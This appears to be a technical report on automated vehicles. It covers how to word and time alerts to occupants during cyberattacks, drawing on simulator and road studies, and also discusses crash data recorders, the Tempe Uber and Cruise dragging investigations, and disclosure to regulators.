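An alert might also show the attacker that someone has detected the attack. This is a weak reason for silence once the vehicle has reacted, because a watching attacker can see it slow down. It is a better reason to leave out technical detail, since a message such as "The front lidar is giving false readings" would probably help the attacker more than the passenger.

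Finally, an attacker who controls the display could forge an alert or suppress a real one. This risk affects how the alert should be built, but it isn't a reason to leave the alert out, because an attacker could forge alerts even if the company never sent any.

Panic and needless takeovers are things that experiments can look for. Several research groups have staged attacks on drivers, and a few on passengers.

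### Drivers who notice an attack often carry on

In a Colorado State University thesis, *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, Aliebrahimi (2022) tested how people respond to attacks when they get no alert. Twenty people aged 21 to 48 each took four drives in a simulated Level 2 car, which they had to supervise as drivers. They didn't know the study was about cyberattacks. The table shows how many of the 20 noticed each attack and how many stopped the car.

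| Attack as the driver saw it | Noticed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A bright light blinds the windscreen and the sensors | 19 | 13 |
| The car doesn't recognise an altered stop sign | 15 | 10 |
| The instrument panel keeps going blank | 19 | 0 |
| Traffic lights switch between green and red every two seconds | 19 | 14 |

People noticed the attack in 72 of the 80 drives, but they stopped in only 37 and did nothing in 34. "Noticed" means they picked out the odd event in a multiple-choice question afterwards, so they may not have suspected an attack.

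Aliebrahimi counted a full stop as the safest response in every case. That is debatable when the instrument panel is blank at 55 mph, where driving on to a safe place seems reasonable. Seven people noticed that they couldn't see through the windscreen but let the car continue, which is harder to defend.

Drivers reacted faster to an attack and stopped in a shorter distance when they knew how to respond. *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, a study listed by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, tested 50 people who drove a medium heavy-duty vehicle on a real road until an attack hit the instrument cluster. The average reaction time was 30.29 seconds for drivers who knew nothing about the attack beforehand, 16.12 seconds for those who knew one might happen, and 7.53 seconds for those who also had a basic procedure for responding. Everyone with the procedure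 stopped. Among drivers without professional training, the stopping distance was 224 metres with the procedure and 828 metres in the group that knew nothing. For professionals, the figures were 254 and 520 metres.

This is the best evidence on drivers because it comes from a real vehicle on a real road. It probably overstates how much a procedure would help in daily use, because the drivers who had one also expected an attack that day. An ordinary owner might get the same advice at the dealership and not need it until three years later.

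Neither experiment supports the fear that drivers will overreact. Without guidance, they were more likely to do too little or to do it late.

### Warnings with and without an instruction

In-car warnings helped less than the Oak Ridge procedure, and their wording seems to be part of the reason. Wang, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*, studied 32 drivers with an average age of 20 at the University of Massachusetts. Eight received training, eight received warnings during the drive, eight received both and eight neither. The training was a 10- to 15-minute slide presentation on what attacks can do and how to respond.

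The participants apparently drove the simulated car themselves. They heard a siren with no emergency vehicle nearby, then saw warning lights flash on the dashboard, and on the last drive the car wove between lanes because the experimenter had taken control of it. A warning followed about five seconds after each event began. The warning for the siren and the dashboard lights was "Your comfort and convenience might be impacted. Distraction might be caused". The warning for the weaving was "Your safety is compromised. Slow down and prepare to pull over".

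The table shows how much average speed fell, in miles per hour, after each event. Each figure combines two of the four groups, so half the drivers in the "warning" column also had training.

| Event | No warning | Warning | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siren | 8.9 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 12.9 |
| Dashboard lights | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| Weaving car | 9.4 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 14.7 |

Two of these differences in slowing were statistically significant: training's effect for the dashboard lights and the warning's effect for the weaving car. So the warning made a clear difference to speed only when it included an instruction. This makes sense, because a message about comfort gives people no reason to brake. But the instruction always came with the most alarming event, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the alarm people felt.

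A drawback of training was that trained drivers slowed down without looking around, which could cause a collision from behind. After the weaving, they checked their mirrors or changed their grip on the wheel 1.8 times on average, compared with 5.2 times for untrained drivers. An instruction to slow down should therefore give drivers time to check their mirrors.

Parker, Zhang and colleagues, in *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* (2022), analysed video of what appear to be the same 32 drivers, so the two papers count as one experiment. Drivers looked at the warnings whenever they appeared but didn't necessarily act on them. Training alone raised the odds of pulling over (the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so) to about 6.6 times those of drivers who had neither training nor warnings. Training and warnings together raised them to about 52 times. With eight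 people in each group, the true figure for the combination could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to over 400, but even the low end is an increase.

Some drivers pulled over for the false siren, waited until it stopped, drove on and pulled over again when it restarted. They were right to, because pulling over is sensible whether or not a siren is real. Alerts can likewise give instructions that are safe to follow even if the alarm is false or an attacker forged it. Much of the argument against alerting occupants doesn't apply to such instructions. "Slow down" and "stay seated" are usually safe in this way, but "get out" isn't.

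### The time a fallback user has

A fallback user may be reading or typing when an alert comes. Ban and Jeon, in *Investigating drivers’ responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks* (2025), put 45 people aged 20 to 35 in a simulated Level 4 car at Virginia Tech. Fifteen had no task, 15 typed on a laptop, and 15 typed while playing a spoken word game. After about two minutes, a beep sounded and a message of around 25 words appeared on the centre screen. Some messages concerned privacy or convenience, such as a changed phone name. Others seemed to concern safety, such as a false speed reading. The car drove normally throughout.

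Everyone pressed a pedal in response, as instructed, after an average of 3.79 seconds with no task, 4.57 seconds while typing and 4.62 seconds with both tasks. People were no faster when the message concerned safety. A 25-word message takes about ten seconds to speak. Silent reading is quicker, but many people probably pressed the pedal before they finished reading, so the times measure how quickly they noticed the message more than how quickly they understood it.

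The distracted groups also noticed little of what was around the car, scoring 29 and 30 out of 100 on tests of this, compared with 84 for people without a task. A distracted person may therefore have a foot on the pedal and still not know there is a lorry in the next lane.

The table compares these times and those from the Oak Ridge study with the ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157. A car at 130 km/h covers about 361 metres in ten seconds.

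| Person and situation | Average response | Distance at 130 km/h | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, no other task | 3.79 s | 137 m | 6.2 s |
| Simulator, typing | 4.57 s | 165 m | 5.4 s |
| Real road, with a response procedure | 7.53 s | 272 m | 2.5 s |
| Real road, told only that an attack might happen | 16.12 s | 582 m | None |
| Real road, told nothing | 30.29 s | 1,094 m | None |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the people in the simulator responded to a beep, while the drivers on the road reacted to the attack itself. Many people are also slower than the averages. In the group with two tasks, someone two standard deviations slower than average would take 8.3 seconds to press the pedal and travel 300 metres in that time. If the vehicle runs a second check before making the request, it travels another 36 metres for each second the check takes.

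Since a severe failure can cut short the ten seconds allowed for a takeover, the vehicle must be able to keep itself safe without the fallback user. A takeover request can bring extra help, but it shouldn't be the main defence against an attack.

Handing over control also assumes that the car works. If the attack affects the steering or brakes the person would use, handing over could make things worse. The vehicle should ask him to drive only when the ADS is less trustworthy than the manual controls.

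### Messages that hold attention

An unhelpful message can take up time needed for a useful one. *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers' Trust and Attitudes* (Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulator study at Coventry University, which 37 of 38 participants finished. They were fallback users in the strict sense, who could do a word puzzle while the car drove along a motorway. On one drive, the car overtook without using its indicators and gave no alert. On another, a ransom demand appeared on the centre screen.

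The ransom message came from the attacker, and the car gave no warning to explain it. Some drivers took it for spam or a glitch. One asked, "Is it the tablet or the automated driving system that is hacked?" Others doubted whether they could take back control, and some ignored the message or thought it was the carmaker's problem. The published answers cover only the ransomware drive, so they don't show whether people coped better with the silent failure.

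Ban and Jeon report that a later paper from Payre's group found that some drivers looked at a ransomware message for more than 12 seconds. That is longer than the ten-second minimum, and a car travelling at 130 km/h covers 433 metres in 12 seconds. By contrast, the busiest participants in Ban and Jeon's own study kept looking at the laptop for longer after the alert and looked less at the car's screen.

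A fallback user therefore needs a sound or a voice that doesn't come through the affected screen. It should direct the user to look at the road and indicate whether the car is still driving itself. Payre and colleagues recommend a separate acoustic and visual warning that confirms the state of the vehicle and its automation. They suggest calling for assistance after the trip, which seems too late if the attack affects the driving.

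It is less clear how much an explanation adds to the instruction. In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues varied the type of attack and whether drivers got an explanation in a Level 3 simulator at Penn State. In preliminary results, the benefit of explanations appeared to depend on the attack. They give no figures, so a designer can't yet tell which attacks need explaining. A plausible guess is that explanations help most when people can't see the attack's effect for themselves.

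### What an alert lets a passenger do

A passenger can't take over, so evidence about pedals and steering wheels barely applies to her. The closest experiment is in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions* (Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2026). Fifty people sat in the front passenger seat of a simulated robotaxi at Coventry. Each took a normal ride, a ride where the taxi changed its route without notice, and a ride where the tablet froze and displayed a demand for payment to continue. The order varied between people. The table shows their average ratings out of 5.

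| Rating | Normal ride | Silent route change | Ransom message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Confidence in privacy | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Willingness to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

The silent route change lowered trust about as much as the ransom message did, with no statistically significant difference between them. Silence evidently doesn't preserve trust when passengers can see that something is wrong. An attack they can't perceive might not lower their trust at all, but nobody tested one.

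The experiment also didn't test an honest alert from the taxi company, so we don't know from it whether one would have helped. It relied on questionnaires, and ratings of perceived safety are a poor guide to panic because a passenger can feel very unsafe and still sit quietly with her belt on.

The tablet also contained the SOS function. In a real taxi with this layout, a ransom message that took over the screen would probably block that function just when the passenger wanted help. A physical call button with its own connection would avoid this.

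Until someone observes how people behave after such alerts, the best guide is what the alert lets the passenger do. If she is safest in her seat, the message should say so. If the screen shows a false instruction, she needs to be told it is false before she follows it. If the taxi has already stopped using a suspect sensor and is driving normally, she can do nothing useful, and telling her immediately would mostly worry her.

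A passenger rarely needs to respond to data theft while in the car, since changing a password that evening is usually soon enough. But if a compromised screen asks for her card details, the car has to warn her before she types them in.

### Trust after an attack

The evidence doesn't favour keeping quiet about an attack to protect a company's reputation. *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments led from Cardiff University with participants in the UK and Japan. In the first, 163 people in the UK saw a rating of 0.8, 3.0 or 4.8 stars for a fully automated car's cyber readiness. They then watched animations in which the car passed a bus several times before its dashboard malfunctioned and beeped. The researchers told them that this was a cyber attack, and after the ride they read either four positive or four negative statements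 about the company's response.

Trust in the car fell from about 80 out of 100 before the ride to 34 at the end, and trust in the company fell from 70 to 33. A high readiness rating made no significant difference to trust after the attack, but the company's response did. Trust ended at about 44 for the car and 48 for the company after a good response, compared with about 25 and 18 after a bad one. People who read about a bad response also blamed the company more and were less willing to use any automated vehicle, including those of other companies.

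So a good response limits the damage, but 44 is still far below 80. Trust may also be slow to return once the vehicle works again. In a simulator study by Lim and colleagues (2024), cited by Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, trust recovered only partly after the system went back to driving without errors. If people stay wary after seeing the car drive properly, a message that the company has fixed the problem is unlikely to reassure them at once.

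They also cite research on data breaches in which late disclosure caused a larger immediate loss of trust and left fewer chances to repair it. That research wasn't about vehicles, but it suggests that a company gains little by waiting for passengers to hear about an attack from someone else.

Lower trust isn't always a bad result, because people have good reason to trust a hacked car less until the company has fixed the vulnerability. An alert that kept their trust at 80 would have misled them.

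### How real the attacks seemed

Several of Payre's participants said that the hacking didn't feel real or that they were aware of being in a simulation, even though the researchers had tried to make the threat personal by collecting a name, an email address and a password at the start. People who don't believe in an attack may ignore a warning that they would obey on a motorway, or stay calm when a real attack would frighten them. The experiments therefore can't rule out either underreaction or panic.

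The participants were also mostly young. Wang's were 18 to 26, and Ban and Jeon's were no older than 35. In Alam's study, 80% had a master's degree or a doctorate. These studies don't show what a frightened 75-year-old or a parent with a child in the back would do. With eight people per group, Wang's study could detect only large effects, and the events always came in the same order, so drivers may have learned to expect trouble.

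### Whether to call it an attack

None of these experiments compared the word "attack" with a neutral description followed by the same instruction. Thirteen of Ban and Jeon's 45 participants did ask for spoken alerts that would indicate an attack, explain the situation and suggest what to do. But they were imagining an alert, so their answers don't show how people behave when they hear one.

Ban and Jeon suggest a message that begins "Unauthorized GPS spoofing detected" and then asks the driver to confirm the route. Few people know what GPS spoofing is, and the request to the driver comes last. A message such as "Check your route. The car's location may be wrong" puts the action first and would also be true if the satellite signal were just poor.

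The first alert should generally describe the effect and leave out the cause. The vehicle usually can't distinguish a real attack from a false alarm at that point, so an alert that said "cyber attack" would be wrong more often than right. The unfamiliar term may also distract the occupant from the instruction.

The message must not give a false cause. "We have a minor software fault" is a lie if staff know that someone has tampered with the taxi. "The taxi can't rely on one of its sensors" is true whether the cause is a fault or tampering. If the passenger asks whether someone has hacked the taxi and remote staff aren't sure, they can answer, "We don't know yet, but we're treating it as possible."

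Staff should tell occupants during the ride that an attack is happening if they have confirmed it and occupants need to know to protect themselves, for example because the attacker is phoning them and pretending to be staff. Otherwise, the company can tell occupants afterwards, once it can also say what the attacker affected and what occupants should do.

### When silence is defensible

Silence during the ride is defensible only when the vehicle has contained the problem, its behaviour hasn't noticeably changed, and the occupant doesn't need to do anything. If a self-driving taxi slows down sharply, the passenger already knows that something has happened, and saying nothing leaves her to guess what it was.

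The conditions are stricter for a fallback user because he may have to drive within seconds. A vehicle that has lost part of its backup should tell him to be ready to take over, even if it is still driving well. He would miss a few minutes of his film, but he could take over several seconds sooner if needed.

If the company later confirms that an attack affected a trip, it should tell the people who were in the vehicle what happened, even if they weren't alerted at the time. If the alarm was false and nobody noticed anything, a log entry is enough.

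### A rule for wording, timing, channel and escalation

A spoken alert should begin with the action to take, followed by the effect if there is time. Eight words take about three seconds to speak. The instruction should be safe to follow even if the alarm is false or forged, and any riskier instruction needs confirmation through a second channel. Speech should bypass the display computer. The vehicle should never ask for a payment or a password during an alert, and the company can tell people this before their first ride.

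For a fallback user, the vehicle first checks that the manual controls still work. If they do, it could use the sequence below. The timings follow Regulation 157, and the distances assume a steady 130 km/h. Nobody has tested the proposed wording.

| Time | Distance | What the car does | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Keeps driving and asks for help with sound, vibration and a display | "Take over. Look at the road ahead." |
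| By 4 s | 144 m | Makes the signals stronger | "Take over now." |
| 10 s at the earliest | 361 m | Starts to stop if nobody has responded | "Stopping the car. Keep your belt on." |
| After stopping | – | Connects him to support staff | "The car couldn't rely on its sensors. Don't use automated driving yet." |

A forged takeover request is dangerous because it could make a distracted person grab the wheel. The ADS should therefore give up control only if it issued the request itself and detects that the person is watching the road and holding the wheel. If the manual controls are suspect, it should skip the request and go straight to "Stopping the car."

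For a passenger, the alert depends on what she can usefully do.

| Useful action | Alert | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the ride seems normal | None during the ride | Message afterwards if staff confirm an attack |
| None, but the taxi is driving differently | "Driving more slowly as a precaution." | Screen, or speech if she can't see it |
| Stay in her seat | "Stay seated. The taxi is stopping." | Speech, and the screen if it is trustworthy |
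| Disregard the screen | "Ignore the screen. Stay seated. Press the call button." | Speech only |
| Get out | "Get out on the right, onto the pavement." | Speech, confirmed by staff who can see the road |
| Protect her data | Which data the attacker may have, and what to change | Message after the trip |

If the passenger doesn't follow an urgent instruction, the taxi should repeat it and connect her to a person. The taxi should warn her of smoke or fire without waiting for staff to confirm it, because staying inside may be more dangerous than obeying a false alarm.

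### The junction with tampered traffic lights

Suppose someone has tampered with the lights at the junction so that they switch between green and red every two seconds instead of going dark. In Aliebrahimi's version of this scene, the six drivers who didn't stop had all noticed the lights. Good detection is not enough here either, so the taxi needs a rule for when it can't trust a signal. It can treat the lights as if they were out by stopping at the line and crossing when the way is clear.

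The passenger should hear, "The traffic lights aren't working properly. Stopping at the line." This message is true whether the cause is an attack or a broken controller. It also avoids suggesting that someone has attacked the taxi, when the taxi is working as designed. A blind passenger also needs to hear, "Not your stop yet." If her screen then tells her to get out, the problem now affects the taxi itself, and the loudspeaker should tell her to ignore the screen and stay seated.

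A privately owned Level 3 car might need its fallback user to take over at this junction. At 50 km/h, the car travels 139 metres during ten seconds' notice and another 32 metres while braking at 3 m/s², so it must request the takeover at least 171 metres before the stop line. If it needs four seconds to detect that the lights are switching abnormally, it must start monitoring them about 227 metres away. If a bend or a lorry blocks its view until later, the car should stop at the line before issuing the request, "Take over when ready. Traffic lights unreliable."

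The company should also report the lights immediately to the road authority or the police, who can send someone to direct traffic. Telling the passenger about an attack during the ride would not have changed what she needed to do, which was to stay seated. If an investigation later confirms the tampering, she can learn about it from a note in her trip record.

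## Reconstructing and explaining a decision after an incident

Before a taxi company can tell a passenger that someone tampered with the traffic lights at the junction, investigators have to establish what happened. They need to know what the taxi's software detected, which actions it evaluated, which software version it was running, which alerts it gave and when, and whether anyone could have altered the records.

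A passenger may only want to hear "Giving way to a cyclist." Investigators would also want the totals from the planner's cost table, 8 for going on and 5 for stopping, because these show how close the decision was. They need the software version because other taxis running it may have the same fault, and the time of each alert to see whether anyone had a chance to respond.

### The recorder in the 2026 UN rules

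An ordinary event data recorder stores a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. The UN rule for these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, excludes location, driver information, and the date and time. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) separately records what the automated driving system (ADS) did. According to TRL, a British transport research organisation, a DSSAD must keep data for a defined period, let authorised people retrieve them in a standard format, and protect them from tampering.

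UN Regulation 157 has required a simple data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) since 2021. It logs events such as a takeover request or an emergency manoeuvre, with the reason where there is one, the date, and the time to within a second. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version. The log can establish whether a car issued a takeover request before a crash, but it contains no picture of the road.

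Regulation 185 and its global equivalent go further, though neither binds manufacturers yet. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that an April correction made it mandatory to record visual images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* reports that in February the drafters also approved definitions for detected objects, which should help investigators compare the images with what the software identified. The drafters had not yet agreed on fire-resistant storage, so a fire in the car might destroy the record.

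The recorder's usefulness depends heavily on what triggers it. The two UN texts tie some of their reporting thresholds to the triggers of ordinary event data recorders. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the industry groups OICA and CLEPA object that several of these triggers are poor signs of a crash in lorries and buses. They say a sudden-deceleration trigger, for example, is too sensitive if the vehicle has to store the data for several months. They want a trigger based on the airbag system, or a new independent one, alongside a detected collision.

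A recorder triggered only by a collision misses close calls. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed a trigger in November 2025 based on time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the vehicle is approaching it. A taxi travelling at 14 metres a second towards a cyclist standing 28 metres ahead has a time to collision of two seconds. With a threshold of two seconds, the recorder would save the images even if the taxi then stopped in time.

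Neither trigger would help explain why a taxi waits at the dark junction for ten minutes, because nothing is about to collide. The cause may also lie outside the vehicle. In the San Francisco blackout, a recorder in one car could not have shown the length of the queue of confirmation requests, so the operator has to keep and preserve its own log of remote support.

The sampling rate matters too, because a recorder that samples twice a second can miss a change that lasts only a tenth of a second, and changes that brief mattered in the Tempe crash. GlobalAutoRegs reported in August 2026 that governments and industry still disagreed about recording frequencies for ordinary event data recorders, and that the rules for event data recorders in automated vehicles were still to come.

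### Questions a record can answer

The table compares an end-to-end model with a system that has separate stages and a readable planner. It assumes that the recorder triggered and that its data survived.

| Question | Separate stages | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Was the ADS driving? | Yes, from the event log | Yes, from the event log |
| When did it alert someone? | Yes, if the clock is precise enough | Yes, if the clock is precise enough |
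| What did the cameras show? | Yes, within the recording interval | Yes, within the recording interval |
| What did the software think it saw? | Yes, from the object list | Only if developers built in a readable output |
| Why did it choose that action? | Yes, if it stored the planner's costs or rules | Not from the record alone |
| Would it have acted differently without the cyclist? | By recalculating the costs | By rerunning the model on altered input |
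| Who is to blame? | No | No |

To explain a decision by an end-to-end model, investigators have to rerun the software and see what changes the decision. They need the exact software version, the complete sensor input and whatever the model had stored from earlier moments. A compressed video for human viewers may differ from the images the network processed. Alpamayo starts from random numbers, so a rerun with identical images could produce a different path unless the vehicle recorded those numbers.

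If the model generated a written reason before it acted, the vehicle should store that text with a timestamp. Investigators can use it as a lead, but they still have to test it, because the model's path may not have depended on it.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines levels for specifying how transparent a system should be, from 0 (not at all) to 5. It has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, level 1 is documentation and level 2 is interactive training. At level 3 the system answers "Why did you just do that?", at level 4 it answers "What would you do if...?", and at level 5 it continuously explains its behavior and adapts to the user.

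The separate grades are useful because a taxi could answer every passenger's question and still store nothing an investigator could use. But a high level for users isn't always desirable, since many passengers in the experiments disliked continuous explanation. Someone writing a specification could reasonably choose level 3 for passengers and a higher level for investigators. A level also doesn't establish that an answer is faithful, which requires the kind of testing used on driving models.

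### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The most detailed public example of such a reconstruction is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. An Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. A test operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and step in when necessary. The table traces the vehicle's record.

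| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
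| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Holds back braking for one second, with no alert |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's past positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each apparently standing still. The system also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never labelled her a pedestrian.

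Investigators needed Uber to explain the one-second delay, which it had built in because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. Uber relied on the operator to respond in an emergency, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. When the alert came, the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian.

The risk of a false alarm is a good reason to hesitate before braking hard, but a much weaker reason to withhold a warning sound. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late, since drivers with no other task in Ban and Jeon's simulator took 3.79 seconds on average to press a pedal. The operator needed an earlier alert that the software kept changing its label for the object ahead. An alert at the second change, 4.2 seconds before impact, would have left just enough time for an average response. Uber would have had to test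 how often such alerts were false, because people learn to ignore constant beeping.

Investigators also used the records to check people's accounts. The operator told them that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's data showed no interaction after she re-engaged the ADS about 19 minutes earlier, and the cabin camera showed her looking down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

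Uber supplied most of the data, so investigators compared Uber's speed and motion records with those in Volvo's control modules and found them consistent. But a communication delay made it unclear whether the slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel. The dashcam video also made the road look considerably darker than it had looked to investigators who visited the site at the same hour, so even unedited video can mislead.

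Volvo then simulated what its standard safety system would have done if it had been on. The system switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Across 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, it would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car would have avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo, but no recording of the crash could show what the disabled system would have done.

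Officials in Arizona had not received an explanation either. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, most of them minor. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, state bodies told investigators they had collected no safety information from developers. Arizona could have asked how the system handled people crossing mid-block, and the answer would have been alarming.

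### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise had good records within hours of a crash but gave regulators an incomplete account. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent, quoted in Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response*, found that the car had classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

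"Side impact detected, pulling over" would have faithfully explained the car's decision, but it would have left out that a woman was under the car, so investigators also needed the video.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, gives the following times.

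| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The crash |
| Within minutes | A 14-second video, which ends before the dragging, reaches staff |
| 12:53 a.m. | Cruise posts a press release that doesn't mention the dragging |
| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video is ready, but the system notifies nobody |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells colleagues that the car moved after the impact |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a link to the full video |
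| Later that day | Cruise briefs regulators and city officials |

More than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before those briefings. Cruise meant to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it clearly or completely, and staff did not mention the dragging. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) reports that two people familiar with the video thought the dragging was easy to miss anyway.

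Cruise's briefings left out that, after the impact, its car drove forward and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed the cars, and NHTSA both needed to know this because the second movement was the part of the accident that resulted from a decision by the robotaxi's own software. Cruise's staff were preoccupied with showing that the Nissan had hit her first, which was true but didn't explain why their car then drove forward.

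Cruise's employees say they discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies the same day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and its parent company GM, found no evidence that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. But the firm didn't interview the regulators, so its finding rests mainly on Cruise's documents and its employees' recollections. The firm still condemned Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure (Fortune, 2024).

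The Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise's chief executive resigned and nine other executives lost their jobs, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

A forensic review could not determine which version of the video Cruise had shown the department. Companies should therefore send regulators the video file itself with a written account of the main events, and keep a copy of exactly what they sent.

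A fixed recording interval could create a similar gap. A recording that ends seven seconds after the first impact could miss some of the dragging, depending on how long the car paused before it pulled forward. The recorder should start a new interval if the vehicle moves again after a collision.

### Protecting the record from changes

Investigators have to consider that an attacker, the company or a faulty component may have altered the data. A practical safeguard is to give each log entry a hash that also covers the previous entry's hash. If someone changes the time of an alert, the hashes of that entry and all later ones no longer match. The vehicle can regularly send its latest hash to an independent body, so that the company can't rebuild the whole chain unnoticed.

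This shows whether anyone changed the log after the vehicle wrote it, but not whether the original sensor data were genuine. To check the data, investigators need a second source, such as the Volvo modules in Tempe or footage from a nearby shop.

### Disclosure, secrecy and the people harmed

Carmakers accept that regulators need technical information but want limits on who else gets it. In its comments to NHTSA on the global regulation, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) asks for confidentiality agreements, redacted public versions and disclosure of only the minimum needed for a safety assessment. It worries that safety cases, incident reports and DSSAD data would together expose manufacturers to an "unprecedented legal burden" in American courts, where each side can demand documents from the other. It also wants protection against internal safety analyses being used as admissions.

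Engineers may write less candidly about a hazard if they expect their words to be used in a lawsuit. But recorder data show what the vehicle did, not what an engineer thought, and they may be the only evidence available when someone was unconscious or killed.

US law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, so that the agency can look for causes without deciding who pays. People harmed in a crash who sue must therefore prove the same facts by other means, often from the company's own logs. If courts also restricted access to those logs, they might learn what happened from a public report but be unable to prove it in court.

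A trial over a fatal 2019 crash shows how much can depend on such data. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for the crash, which involved Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that left a person responsible for driving. The Associated Press reported that the plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash, and that a forensic expert they hired then recovered the material. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data were there.

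Recordings that help explain an incident can also invade people's privacy. Cabin video can show whether an operator was watching the road, but it also films everyone who rides. The Alliance points out that several US states restrict biometric data, which may include gaze tracking. Cruise employees recalled that the chief executive wanted a short clip partly to avoid showing the pedestrian's disturbing injuries. That was a decent reason not to broadcast the full video, but Cruise could have told the public about the dragging in a written sentence without showing her.

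Security justifies withholding some details from the public, such as the exact threshold at which a detector raises an alarm, but not from an investigator who can keep them confidential. Cruise's former spokesperson wrote that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". That may be legally correct, but a company that publishes an account shouldn't omit the worst thing its vehicle did.

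The table proposes a division that protects legitimate secrets without leaving any of the recipients with a misleading account.

| Recipient | What the company should provide | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Injured person or family | A plain written account and the recordings of the incident | Other people's identities, source code |
| Regulator | The full record, the software version and a written account that includes unfavourable facts | Nothing relevant, but with confidentiality where needed |
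| Accident investigator | The same, plus a way to rerun the software | Nothing relevant |
| Court | Original data that experts for both sides can test | Unrelated trade secrets |
| Public | What happened, the cause once known, and what has changed | Faces, injuries, details useful to an attacker |

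## Arguing the explanations and alerts in a safety case

The writer of a safety case has to look for causes of failure as an incident investigator does, but before anything has happened. To argue that a taxi will cope with tampered traffic lights, for example, the writer has to look for ways in which it might not. If the argument depends on a message such as "Please stay seated", the company also needs evidence that passengers hear it, understand it and follow it.

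### How to build the argument

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) traces the idea of a safety case to industrial disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. He describes most safety arguments as inductive, meaning the evidence makes a claim more probable without proving it.

The basic parts come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "The taxi detects tampered lights in time". The evidence for it might be a record of track tests. The argument is the reason this evidence supports the claim, and it usually rests on assumptions. Track tests support a claim about city streets only if the lights, weather and speeds on the track resemble those in the city. A defeater, which Toulmin called a "rebuttal", is a doubt that would defeat the claim if justified, for example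 that a lorry could hide the lights.

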